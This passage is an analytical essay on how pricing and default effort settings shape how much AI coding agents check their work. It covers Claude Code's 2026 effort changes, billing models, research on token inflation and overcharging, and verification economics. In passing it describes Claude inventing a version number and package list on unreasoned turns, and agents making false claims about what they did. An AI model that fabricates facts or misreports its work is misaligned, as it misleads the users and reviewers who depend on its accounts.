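Cherny gave a more revealing answer after reading five transcripts from another user. These sessions had been set to high effort throughout, so the new default didn't cause their errors. Claude had done no thinking on the turns where it made something up, including a version number and a list of software packages, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. These are only a few cases, but comparing turns within the same sessions removes many of the differences that complicate the larger analysis. Cherny suggested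 turning adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts soon posted another poor result.

### Which change did the damage

The known changes overlapped, but their dates rule out some explanations for the logs.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Could it explain the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Adaptive thinking | Yes, unless the developer had turned it off |
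| March 4 to April 7 | Medium effort by default | From March only, and not at a manual setting of maximum |
| March 5 to 12 | Thinking hidden | Not a change in thinking, according to Cherny |
| March 26 to April 10 | Caching bug | Only the last week |
| April 16 to 20 | Word limits | No, since the logs had ended |

The new default can't explain most of the decline. Estimated thinking fell by about 1,600 characters between early February and mid-March, and more than nine tenths of that fall came before the default changed. Reads per edit were already down to 2.8 in the week of February 16 and 3.2 the week after. They averaged about 2.0 in the three full weeks after the change. Medium effort could have caused this further drop of a third by making Claude check less, but so could the developer's move to more sessions and new projects.

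Of the known possible causes of February's decline, adaptive thinking fits the timing best. The evidence is still circumstantial, and adaptive thinking can't be the cause if the developer had turned it off before the decline.

Other users' experiences don't settle the matter. In the thread under Cherny's reply, a developer who used Claude through a different harness reported the same deterioration, which changes inside Claude Code would not explain. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its staff's own use. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints first looked like ordinary variation.

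Some users also doubted that delay was the real motive, including one commenter quoted by InfoQ who suspected that Anthropic was using "latency" as an excuse to make idle sessions as cheap as possible to serve. Less thinking saves the provider money and the user time, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which mattered more. Anthropic had named token use as a reason alongside delay, and told Fortune that computing capacity was a constraint across the industry. Fortune (2026) also reported that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions over the episode.

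### Default effort levels since then

The defaults for Anthropic's Opus models have moved several times.

| When | Model | Default in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | high |
| March 4 | Opus 4.6 | medium |
| April 7 | Opus 4.6 | high |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | xhigh |
| Late May | Opus 4.8 | high |
| November | Opus 5 | high |
| November | Opus 5.5 | medium |

Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also default to medium effort, while Fable 5.1 defaults to high, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 defaulted to medium as well.

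The return to medium doesn't necessarily repeat the March change, because Anthropic calibrates the levels separately for each model. Users therefore can't compare how much two models check their work by comparing the names of the levels. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, and in Anthropic's tests of coding and knowledge work, it did at least as well at medium as Opus 5 did at high. But Anthropic also relied on its own tests to judge medium effort in March, and those tests missed what some users cared about.

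Effort settings seem to affect checking as well as thinking. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Claude tried more edge cases, verified more of its work, and made more decisions on its own at higher effort levels. At lower levels, it returned a starting point sooner, which suits users who plan to review each result. Anthropic recommends high effort for tasks where verification matters or edge cases are likely, such as fixing a bug in existing code.

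Too much effort can also make answers worse. Anthropic warns in its training material that a model may reach a correct answer, keep verifying it, and then abandon it. This is the harmful flip described earlier, and the extra checking also makes the user wait longer and pay for more tokens. Anthropic therefore advises testing the maximum effort level before adopting it widely.

A user who chose high effort after the March episode may no longer have it. Claude Code now saves the level separately for each model, and Opus 5.5 ignores the general preference that earlier versions stored in a user's settings, so someone who upgrades starts at medium until they choose again. Teams can avoid this with a project-wide setting, which applies to every model, and administrators can cap the level employees can use.

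A critic also may not run at the effort level the user chose. In Claude Code, a subagent on the same model as the main conversation follows the session's effort level. A subagent on a different model does not, though its own definition can set a level. A developer who raises the effort level for an important task and has a different model review the result may therefore get more careful work without a more careful review.

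## How pricing changes the incentive to check

A provider's billing scheme determines whether it makes or loses money when its customers' agents check their work more. The table shows the effect of one more check under four billing schemes.

| Billing scheme | Who pays for the check | When the seller earns more from it | What holds the seller back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | Customer | Always | Cheaper rivals |
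| Flat subscription | Seller | Only if it keeps a customer from leaving | Customers leaving |
| Per completed outcome | Seller | Only if it makes the outcome count | The definition of an outcome |
| Review sold separately | Customer | Whenever a customer buys one | Customers declining |

Many products combine these. A subscription may include a monthly allowance and charge by the token after that.

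### Per-token billing

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, modeled a market in which providers charge for compute and also decide how much of it to use on each answer. That compute includes longer thinking, extra attempts and checks. As a provider uses more, the answers get better, but its costs and the price rise too. The model has three basic quantities, all in dollars:

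- user value = quality − price
- provider's profit = price − cost
- welfare = user value + profit = quality − cost

The price cancels out of total welfare because it only moves money from the user to the provider. The key assumption is that the price rises faster than the cost as the provider uses more compute, so the provider makes more profit on each answer.

In the paper's example, two providers each have a low and a high setting and charge 25% more than their costs. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, so a right answer is worth $2.

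| Provider and setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User value | Profit if chosen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| First, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Second, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Second, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

The user is better off with the first provider whichever setting it uses, because the second offers at most $0.375. The first provider can therefore choose the more profitable setting. The high setting earns it $0.25 instead of $0.0625, even though the low setting produces more welfare, $1.15 instead of $0.80.

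Competition limits this. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if users always pick the best offer, the strongest provider will use as much compute as it can while still beating the best offer its rivals could make. If the second provider could offer $0.60 of value, the first would lose the user at its high compute setting, so it would have to use the low one.

The high setting is wasteful here because a right answer is worth only $2. It costs an extra $0.75 and raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, a gain worth $0.40. If a right answer were worth more than $3.75, the high setting would produce more welfare. Errors in professional work often cost more than that, so a provider that profits from extra checking may often be selling something worth having.

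A customer who controls the setting pays an extra $0.94 for the high setting, including the provider's margin, so it is worth choosing only if a right answer is worth more than $4.69. If a right answer is worth between $3.75 and $4.69, the customer has no financial incentive to buy the extra compute, even though it is worth what it costs to produce.

Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulated markets with real models. In one, nine providers offered small Llama and Qwen models for grade-school mathematics problems. Each provider could generate between 1 and 64 answers to a question and have a scoring model choose the best. Once no provider could gain by changing its level of compute, the best choice of levels would have produced 19% more welfare than the market did, which is the paper's headline figure of up to 19% inefficiency. In a market of three reasoning models, the inefficiency was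 only about 0.6%.

These figures come from simulations that assume a profit margin and a value for accuracy. The reported totals imply that a right answer was worth about 0.8 cents, so the 19% applies to questions where a right answer is worth very little. The simulations also assume that every user values accuracy equally and that the provider sets the level of compute, whereas many real customers can change the effort level themselves.

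The proposed remedy is an auction. Each provider bids a quality and a price, and the one offering the most value wins. The user pays an amount that leaves them exactly as well off as the second-best bid would have. The winner keeps any further gain, so it does best by choosing the level of compute that maximizes welfare. In the nine-provider simulation, the number of answers generated per question fell from 16 to 2 and welfare rose by 25%. Much of that gain came from the best model winning all the business rather than from the reduction in compute.

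An auction doesn't necessarily help the user. In the two-provider example, the first provider would switch to its low setting and win. The user would then pay $0.90 and be left with $0.50 of value, compared with $0.55 without the auction. An auction also requires someone to measure the quality of the answers.

### Paying for tokens that add nothing

The provider in this model uses more compute than the user would want, but the extra compute improves the answer. A dishonest provider could charge for tokens that don't improve it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways to do this, such as adding a hidden instruction to every request. Each made the answers of four open-weight models more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. The customer can read all the extra text but can't see what caused it.

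They also built a test that needs no access to the provider's systems. An auditor sends a question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. A normal service's answer gets much longer the second time, but an already inflated answer has little room to grow. In experiments, the test caught about 85% of inflated services, with a false alarm rate below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 real services.

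A flag doesn't prove fraud, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens the output, even one meant to improve quality. A hidden instruction to double-check every answer could qualify. A customer who sees only a longer answer and a larger bill would have trouble telling this checking apart from padding.

Providers can still overcharge when customers see every attempt. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, studied providers that charge for each attempt in a majority vote and promise to stop once the result is clear. Suppose the rule is to stop when one answer leads by two votes, and the first two attempts both give A. A dishonest provider can generate another attempt, get B, and report it as the second of three. The vote then stands at two to one, which appears to justify another attempt. Every attempt is genuine, and the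 reported order follows the rule. Qiu and colleagues found that providers could overcharge this way even under the strongest statistical audit they considered.

### Flat subscriptions

Under a flat fee, the provider's incentive reverses. This derivation adapts the model of Artola Velasco and colleagues, who did not analyze this case. If a fixed fee *F* replaces the price that rises with compute, the provider's profit is *F* minus its cost, so every extra token reduces profit.

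Suppose the first provider in the example charges $1.00 per answer at either setting. It earns $0.75 at the low setting and nothing at the high one, so it chooses the low one. The user stays because they get $0.40 of value, just above the $0.375 they would get from the rival.

If the fee is $1.25, the low setting leaves the user with only $0.15, so they switch to the rival. The provider has to use the high setting to keep them, although it then earns only $0.25. The threat of losing customers therefore stops a flat-fee provider from cutting back further, and that threat is stronger when the fee is high or a rival is good.

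The flat fee does no harm when a right answer is worth $2, because the low setting produces more welfare anyway. If a right answer is worth $5, the high setting produces $3.50 of welfare and the low one $3.25. With a fee of $1.50, the low setting still leaves the user better off than the rival would, and it earns the provider $1.25, compared with $0.50 from the high setting. The provider therefore chooses the low setting and skips the extra checking, even though that checking is worth more than it costs.

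The provider could earn more by raising the fee. It could charge up to about $2.62 for the high setting without losing the user, and earn $1.62, while the most it could earn at the low setting is about $1.37. A premium plan with more checking can therefore be profitable, as long as customers can tell that its answers are better.

Real subscriptions are monthly, so the provider has to weigh the cost of a check against the future profit it would lose if the customer left. Suppose that profit is $60. The late check by Qwen3.7-Max costs about $0.045 and, with the error rates assumed earlier, prevents an escaped error in 9% of tasks. Leaving false alarms aside, the check is worth its cost to the provider if an escaped error makes the customer as little as 0.8 percentage points more likely to cancel. A $20 review that prevents an escaped error in one change out of ten would cost the provider more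 than it saves. Even if every such error led to a cancellation, the review would save only $6 on average. A provider can therefore afford to include cheap checks in a subscription, but has a strong reason to charge separately for expensive ones.

Unlike the provider, customers who have paid a flat fee have little reason to limit checking, because another check takes only their time. They will therefore ask for checks that cost the provider more than they are worth, and providers respond by limiting usage. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic, Claude Code draws on each member's usage allowance, while developers who sign in through the company's developer console are billed by the token. If an organization uses both, the same check may be free for one developer but not for another.

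Agents have made flat fees harder to sustain. In *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*, GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same amount. It had absorbed much of the rising cost, and called its old billing model "no longer sustainable". In June 2026 it began charging for tokens at the models' listed rates. A $10 plan now includes $10 of usage, enough for about 100 late checks at the $0.096 each calculated earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra.

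Before the change, GitHub had also tightened its individual plans and stopped letting businesses sign up for Copilot by themselves. It promised to loosen its usage limits once the new billing started, as the derivation predicts, because a provider that charges for each token has less reason to ration them. This account comes from GitHub itself, and the change also made heavy use more expensive. It is evidence that flat fees lead to limits, but not that GitHub had quietly made its agents check less.

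### How much power a default has

*Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models customers who can change the provider's default effort level. The provider sets a price per token and a default number of reasoning tokens, and the customer can keep the default, choose another number or leave. More tokens make the answer more accurate, with diminishing returns, but they cost more and take longer.

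The paper proves that a default changes how much reasoning takes place only if the user values the convenience of not having to choose. Otherwise, the user rejects any default except the amount they would have picked. A user who values the convenience accepts a range of defaults around that amount, so the provider can pick the one in that range that suits it best.

The provider's choice depends on its margin per token, which is the price minus the cost of producing the token and the cost of the delay:

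- If the margin is zero or positive, it sets the largest default the user will accept.
- If the margin is slightly negative, it weighs the loss on each token against what it gains from accuracy, such as a better reputation, and sets the default as close as it can to the best balance.
- If the margin is so negative that even the first reasoning token isn't worth producing, it sets the smallest default the user will accept.

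Gundogan and colleagues illustrated the model with measurements of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on five sets of mathematics and science questions. On all five, the provider's best default was more reasoning than the user would have chosen. On a set of competition problems from 2025, the published parameters imply that the user would choose roughly 1,800 reasoning tokens, while the provider's default would be about 4,200. On two of the sets, the user would have chosen no extra reasoning.

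The size of this gap depends on assumed values for accuracy, waiting and convenience. At the assumed price, 4,200 tokens cost about a fifth of what a right answer is worth, a far larger share than most professional users pay. The model also assumes one provider and one type of user, who knows exactly how accuracy rises with reasoning. Users who don't know this may be even more likely to keep the default.

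The same rule can be applied to a flat fee, though Gundogan and colleagues don't do so. Under a flat fee the token price is zero, so the margin is always negative and the provider never wants the largest default. The user wants more reasoning than under per-token pricing, because the wait is now the only drawback. The more the user values convenience, the further the provider can set the default below the amount the user wants. Some of the Claude Code users who stayed on medium effort in March 2026 may have done so for convenience.

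### Paying for completed outcomes

A seller can also charge only when the agent achieves a result. The seller then pays for the checks and loses revenue when the agent fails, which should give it a reason to check the agent's work adequately. How well this works depends on what counts as a result.

Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges businesses $0.99 each time its agent Fin resolves a conversation with one of their customers. Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, and as assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. A reply such as "Ok thanks" counts as confirmation, but a follow-up question or a request to speak to a person means the issue isn't resolved. Intercom charges only once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers.

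Under this definition, Intercom earns more by preventing mistakes that customers notice. Suppose that in 100 conversations, Fin gives 70 customers a right answer and 10 a wrong answer that they accept, while 20 ask for a person. Intercom charges $0.99 for each of the first 80 and earns $79.20. A check that turned 10 of the 20 failures into satisfactory answers would add $9.90, so Intercom would gain from running it if it cost less than about ten cents per conversation.

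A check that corrected the 10 wrong answers would bring Intercom no extra revenue, because it already charges for those conversations. If the check found the errors but Fin couldn't fix them and passed the customers to a person instead, Intercom could lose $9.90. The most harmful mistakes may be among those Intercom charges for. A customer wrongly told that a refund is on its way has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive, and by then the conversation has probably counted as resolved.

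Even a check as simple as asking "Did that solve your problem?" could cost Intercom money. If the customer leaves without replying, Intercom assumes the problem was resolved and charges $0.99. If the agent asks and the customer says yes, Intercom earns the same $0.99, but if the customer asks for more help, it may earn nothing.

Intercom co-founder Des Traynor told Bloomberg Intelligence that the company charged only "when we did the work properly" (*Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model*). That fairly describes a confirmed resolution, but an assumed one shows only that the customer stopped asking. My AskAI, which sells a competing product, reports in *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* (2026) that Intercom's own model determines which conversations count. Its account deserves some caution because of that competition.

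Intercom has since widened the definition and now charges for "outcomes", which include actions that Fin was set up to perform, so that businesses can involve a person where their rules require it. Intercom charges when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff. This removes part of the penalty for caution, because Fin can collect the details of a disputed payment and pass the case to a person, and Intercom still earns the fee. But the change helps only where the business planned the handoff in advance. Intercom charges nothing when a caller to Fin's telephone version asks for a person.

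Fin also does sales work. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospective buyer meets the business's criteria and $0.99 when it finds that they don't, so a stricter check would reduce Intercom's revenue by $9 for each additional doubtful buyer it rejected. The business would probably notice if its sales staff kept meeting unsuitable buyers, so mistakenly approving them is easier to detect than a wrong answer that a customer accepts.

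Changing the definition of a billable result would change which checks are financially worthwhile for the seller. If Intercom charged only when a customer did not return with the same problem within 30 days, the refund mistake would cost it the $0.99 fee, and a check that prevented the mistake would preserve that fee. For coding agents, the definition can be stronger, such as a code change that passes tests the customer wrote. Even then, the seller gains only from finding errors that the tests would catch.

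### Review sold as a separate service

If a review costs too much to include in a subscription, a company can sell it separately. Anthropic did this in March 2026 with Code Review, a service for its Team and Enterprise customers. Several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault. Another step tests their findings against the code's behavior to remove false alarms, and the service posts the rest as comments ranked by severity. According to Anthropic's documentation, a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, which is charged on top of the customer's plan and doesn't use up its allowance.

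Anthropic runs its Code Review service on nearly all of its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service found problems in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 findings, and in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

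At $20 each, 100 reviews cost $2,000 and lead to substantive comments on 38 more pull requests. That is about $53 per additional pull request, or roughly 44 minutes of a developer's time at the $72 an hour used earlier. The reviews are worth buying if the comments save more than this on average, which seems likely when one of them stops a serious fault. In one case, Code Review flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it.

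A comment doesn't necessarily prevent an error. The figures compare Anthropic's pull requests before and after the service arrived, but code output per engineer had tripled in a year, which may have left people less time to comment. Engineers may also ignore a wrong finding without marking it as wrong. The company that sells the service supplied the figures, and it doesn't report how many faults still reached users.

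Selling reviews separately makes the break-even rule easy to apply. The team that pays for a review is usually also harmed if an error escapes, and it can start reviews manually, only for risky changes. However, some billing settings don't account for risk. If a team chooses a review after every push (each upload of new changes), reviewing five pushes costs about $100. Once the organization reaches its monthly spending cap, Code Review skips even risky pull requests. It posts a notice but doesn't prevent merging.

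A company that sells both the coding agent and the review also has a conflict of interest. Anthropic charges more for a review when more possible issues need verification, so it can earn more from code with more suspected faults, which its own agent may have written. This would give it a reason to leave thorough checking out of the basic product. Claude Code does include a local review command, though, which Claude can start on its own. A deeper cloud version usually costs $5 to $25 after three free runs, according to Anthropic, and only the user can start it. Because the cloud review is charged separately, this limit protects customers from surprise bills, but it also prevents the agent from running the most thorough check even when it has good reason to doubt its work.

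Customers can also buy the review from a separate service. CodeRabbit sells automated reviews for a flat fee of $24 to $90 per developer per month, with limits of 5 to 10 pull request reviews an hour on its standard plans. Bugbot, a reviewer from the coding-software company Cursor, cost $40 per person per month until 2026. That year, Cursor's *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026) announced a switch to charging by use, at an average of $1.00 to $1.50 per review. The table compares reviewing each pull request once with reviewing each one seven times, for a developer who opens 20 a month.

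| Service | 20 reviews | 140 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Code Review | $300 to $500 | $2,100 to $3,500 |
| Bugbot, charged by use | $20 to $30 | $140 to $210 |
| Bugbot, old flat fee | $40 | $40 |
| CodeRabbit | $24 to $90 | $24 to $90 |

The cheaper services may find fewer errors, so they aren't necessarily better value. At 20 reviews a month, CodeRabbit's cheapest plan brings in $1.20 per review, so the company can't spend $20 on inference for each one. It also caps each review at 150 files on that plan and 300 on the next two. The caps limit its costs, but they apply to the largest changes, where Anthropic's reviewer found the most problems.

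Coding agents also make this flat fee harder to sustain, because an agent can request a review after every edit. In March 2026, CodeRabbit began selling credits for unlimited reviews inside agents' coding loops (*Introducing usage-based add-on*, 2026). It still charges the flat fee for ordinary use, but charges by use for the heaviest checking.

Bugbot's switch from a flat fee to usage-based billing is the closest thing to a direct test of how billing affects the seller. Cursor announced the change on May 11, and existing customers move over at their first renewal after June 8 (*Bugbot usage-based billing*, 2026). It also introduced a choice of effort levels. In Cursor's internal runs, high effort found 35% more bugs, and developers still fixed 80% of the bugs it reported. Cursor would have had to pay for that extra effort itself under the flat fee, but it now has a reason to offer it because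 the customer pays.

The same switch gave customers a reason to check less. In *The new usage-based Bugbot pricing punishes iterative workflows and power users*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, Shadesman (2026) describes pull requests that each triggered 7 to 10 reviews as the code developed. The user expected to pay $150 to $200 or more a month under the new prices, and argued that developers would now run Bugbot only once, just before merging. Another user in the thread had already turned it off, partly because the bill didn't show which pull requests had caused the charges. These are two dissatisfied customers, and some of the reviews they gave up may not have been worth $1. Under the break-even rule, though, a review that prevents an escaped error once in 50 runs is worth paying $1.50 for if that error would have cost more than $75.

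## Whether commercial pressure underfunds checking

The Bugbot customers who stopped paying for reviews may have made a mistake, or the reviews may not have been worth the money. Checking is underfunded when another dollar spent on it would prevent more than a dollar of losses. This is the break-even rule, applied to the losses of everyone affected.

Little checking doesn't necessarily mean underfunded checking. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files, but asking it to write more didn't help it solve more tasks, so there is no sign that it should have written more. Checking can also be underfunded in an agent that does a lot of it. Suppose an agent has spent an hour testing a payment system, and a further $5 review has a 1% chance of stopping a $10,000 mistake. The review would prevent $100 of loss on average, so it is worth buying. Whether checking is underfunded depends on the best check still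 available, since a fifth review by the same model may be worthless when a first review by another model would still help.

Checking can be underfunded without commercial pressure being the cause, because a team may not know that a critic would help. Commercial pressure is the cause only if someone has a financial reason to skip a check whose total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost.

### What buyers cannot see

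*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, unlike clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, or wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Repairs are the usual example. The mechanic decides what the car needs and also does the work, so a customer whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed every part on the bill. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes such customers' worries that they will pay for a service they never received or receive treatment they didn't need.

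An agent's checking is partly a credence good. The agent decides how much checking the work needs, does the checking and reports on it, and its reports are often wrong. If the work turns out fine, the buyer can't tell whether the agent checked it well or got it right by luck.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) sets out what the standard economic model predicts for these markets when sellers are self-interested and meet each customer only once. Without liability or any other safeguard, sellers always provide the cheap treatment and charge the price of the expensive one. Customers expect this and buy only if the price is low enough to make the gamble worthwhile. With the study's numbers, total income is 12, half of what it would be if sellers were liable.

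Agent markets differ from this model in ways that help buyers. Customers come back, so a seller has a reputation to lose, and a developer can read the log of the commands an agent ran. Whether sellers do too much or too little also depends on how they bill, because a seller who charges by the token gains from unnecessary work. So the fact that buyers can't see quality doesn't by itself imply that agents do too little checking.

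A seller can also prove its quality by offering a warranty, an idea that *Three Ceilings* (2026) traces to economic research from the 1980s. Suppose a careful seller spends $3 per task on checks and leaves errors in 2% of tasks, while a careless one spends nothing and leaves errors in 10%. Promising $100 for each task with an error costs the careful seller an average of $2 per task and the careless one $10. If customers pay $6 more per task for work with the warranty, the careful seller gains $1 per task after paying for the warranty and its checks, while the careless one would lose $4 by offering the warranty. Customers can then recognize careful sellers without seeing their checks. But this works only if the customer can show that an error occurred and the seller can afford to pay.

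### Effort that nobody measures

Checking also competes with things customers can easily measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes workers who divide their attention between several tasks. If an employer pays for the volume of output and can't observe its quality, workers produce more at the expense of quality. The paper's best-known example is a teacher who is paid based on test scores and therefore neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking.

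In the model, the burden on the worker depends only on total attention, so the worker spends each hour on whichever task pays the most. Raising the reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the neglected task, the weaker the incentives for the measured one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

The same argument applies to companies that build agents. A customer can see an agent's price and time its responses, but can't easily compare how carefully two agents check for rare faults. A company competing for this customer therefore has reason to spend its money on making its agent faster and cheaper. Benchmark scores reduce the problem, because any check that helps an agent pass the hidden tests raises its score. Companies are therefore likely to neglect checking most for faults that benchmarks miss, such as security holes or false claims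 about what the agent did.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose that employers give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure ones to another, so that the two kinds of task don't compete for the same person's attention. Using a critic that only looks for faults is a similar arrangement. Zhang and colleagues' critics outperformed most self-checks, though their fresh context may explain this just as well as their specialization.

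### Losses that fall on other people

The person who runs a coding agent is often not the person who has to deal with its mistakes. This is most obvious in open-source projects, where a contributor can send a pull request to maintainers they have never met. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had reviewed code. Most of the reviewers' concerns were about missing work, not about AI as such. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence beyond the project's automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. If these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them.

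These are opinions and answers to hypothetical scenarios, so they don't measure the burden. Rahman and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to measuring it. One analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. The other estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would have been without AI contributions. If that estimate is right, some of the burden falls on newcomers, including those who never used an agent.

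A check can be worthwhile and still not happen. In the earlier figures, the late check by Qwen3.7-Max costs about $0.11, including false alarms, and prevents an escaped error in 9% of tasks. If each error wastes five minutes of a maintainer's time, worth $6 at $72 an hour, the check saves the maintainer an average of $0.54 per task, but the contributor pays the $0.11 and gets none of the saving.

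Maintainers can shift some of this work back to contributors by rejecting careless changes. In one study cited by Rahman and colleagues, 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. The risk of rejection gives a contributor who wants a change merged a reason to check it, but much less so if they are sending hundreds of changes in the hope that a few succeed.

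Other losses arrive late. After a year, it may be impossible to trace a loss to a skipped check, and the people who skipped it may have moved to another team. The delay only slightly reduces the loss's present value, since at 10% interest, a $1,000 loss a year from now is equivalent to about $909 today.

### Catalini, Hui and Wu on the cost of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow as agents improve. They argue that the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying it falls slowly or rises because verification depends on human time and experience.

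Their model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task *i*,

- cost to automate = *i* / *K*
- cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *K* is the available computing power and stored knowledge, *w* is the human wage, *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, and *S* is the stock of human experience. A company automates a task if automation costs less than the wage, and has people verify the work if that costs less than its verification budget, *B*.

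Suppose the wage is 1 and *K* is 0.4, so companies automate the easiest 40% of tasks, and suppose they can afford to verify the easiest 50%. They then verify everything they automate. If *K* doubles and the cost of verification stays the same, they automate 80% of tasks but can still afford to verify only the easiest 50%, so three eighths of the automated work goes unverified. The unverified share grows in this example because the harder tasks also cost too much to verify.

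Catalini and colleagues add that verification may become more expensive. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if agents take over routine tasks, fewer people will gain that experience. In the model, halving *S* doubles the cost of verifying every task.

A company will deploy unverified work if verification costs more than the company itself would lose from failures. Catalini and colleagues call this "privately rational", because the company keeps the savings while part of the risk falls on others. They warn that using AI as a cheap way to verify AI would increase the amount of work counted as verified but still let errors through, because the two share blind spots. They recommend making companies liable for the damage, which would raise *B*, along with better training for human experts and tools that reveal failures sooner.

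The model explains how underfunding could arise, but a company that leaves work unverified isn't necessarily underfunding verification. If verifying a task costs $500 and would prevent only $50 of losses across everyone affected, the company is right to skip it. Verification is underfunded only when it costs more than the company would save but less than everyone affected, including the company, would save in total. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how many tasks fall in that range.

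They also assume a large penalty for AI verification without measuring it. An audit described in *Three Ceilings* gives this assumption some support. It covered 18 models from six families and found that shared training data and methods make their errors dependent, so combining different verifiers doesn't give independent opinions. But a verifier can still be useful when its errors are dependent. In Zhang and colleagues' most accurate Terminal-Bench design, a critic from the Qwen family raised the scores of two Qwen agents by 15.5 and 10.7 points, compared with an average of about 8 points for the five agents from other companies. That critic could run code, which may explain why it still helped.

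*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It found that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, had cumulatively increased commits (saved code changes) by 180% but releases by only 30%. If companies were shipping whatever their agents produced, releases should have risen about as fast as coding. The gap suggests that something still holds work back before it reaches users, and review may be part of it. The figures could also mean that developers now save their work in smaller pieces, or that customers don't want more releases.

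### Pressure to check more

Some commercial incentives can also increase compute use. In the model by Artola Velasco and colleagues, sellers who charge for compute profit from using more of it, even if it adds little quality. But the extra compute needn't go to checks, and customers can decline extra checks they have to pay for. Agents can therefore do more reasoning than is useful and still check their work too little.

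Customers can also force a company to reverse a cut, as Claude Code's users did with the default effort level. But those users paid for the product, suffered from its mistakes and often noticed them in the same session. The episode is weaker evidence about mistakes that surface months later and harm someone else.

Another objection is that extra tokens often don't improve results. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive attempts at a problem weren't the most accurate, so many agents may already be spending too much. This is a good argument against raising every agent's token budget, but checking could still be underfunded, because a team can waste $2 on repeated file reading and still not pay for a $0.035 critic that would have caught the error.

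### Whether people check the work instead

An agent can reasonably do less checking if a person will catch its mistakes later at a lower cost. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the reviews recorded for pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The last two rows of the table compare agents with people in the same projects.

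| Pull requests | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents', all projects (33,596) | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agents', shared projects (9,616) | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| People's, shared projects (5,574) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Across all the projects, only about one in six agent pull requests had a recorded human review. But within the same projects, people reviewed agents' work about as often as each other's, so much of the apparent neglect comes from projects that review little of anything. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's. These figures would miss cases where a developer read a change carefully without leaving a comment.

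Human review of agents' work may also be increasing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined only merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of those from agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the roughly 14% found for people's pull requests.

But the reviewer is often the person who started the agent. That person was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as the author. Agarwal and colleagues stress that both choices are defensible. They also cite a study that found the opposite trend, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

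*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests. Maintainers merged 68.4% of those that only people reviewed and 45.2% of those that only AI reviewed. Much of the AI feedback was noise, which may have led developers to abandon their changes. But merge rates don't show whether human reviewers do a better job, because people may choose to review changes they already want, and a strict reviewer who catches many errors would also have a low merge rate.

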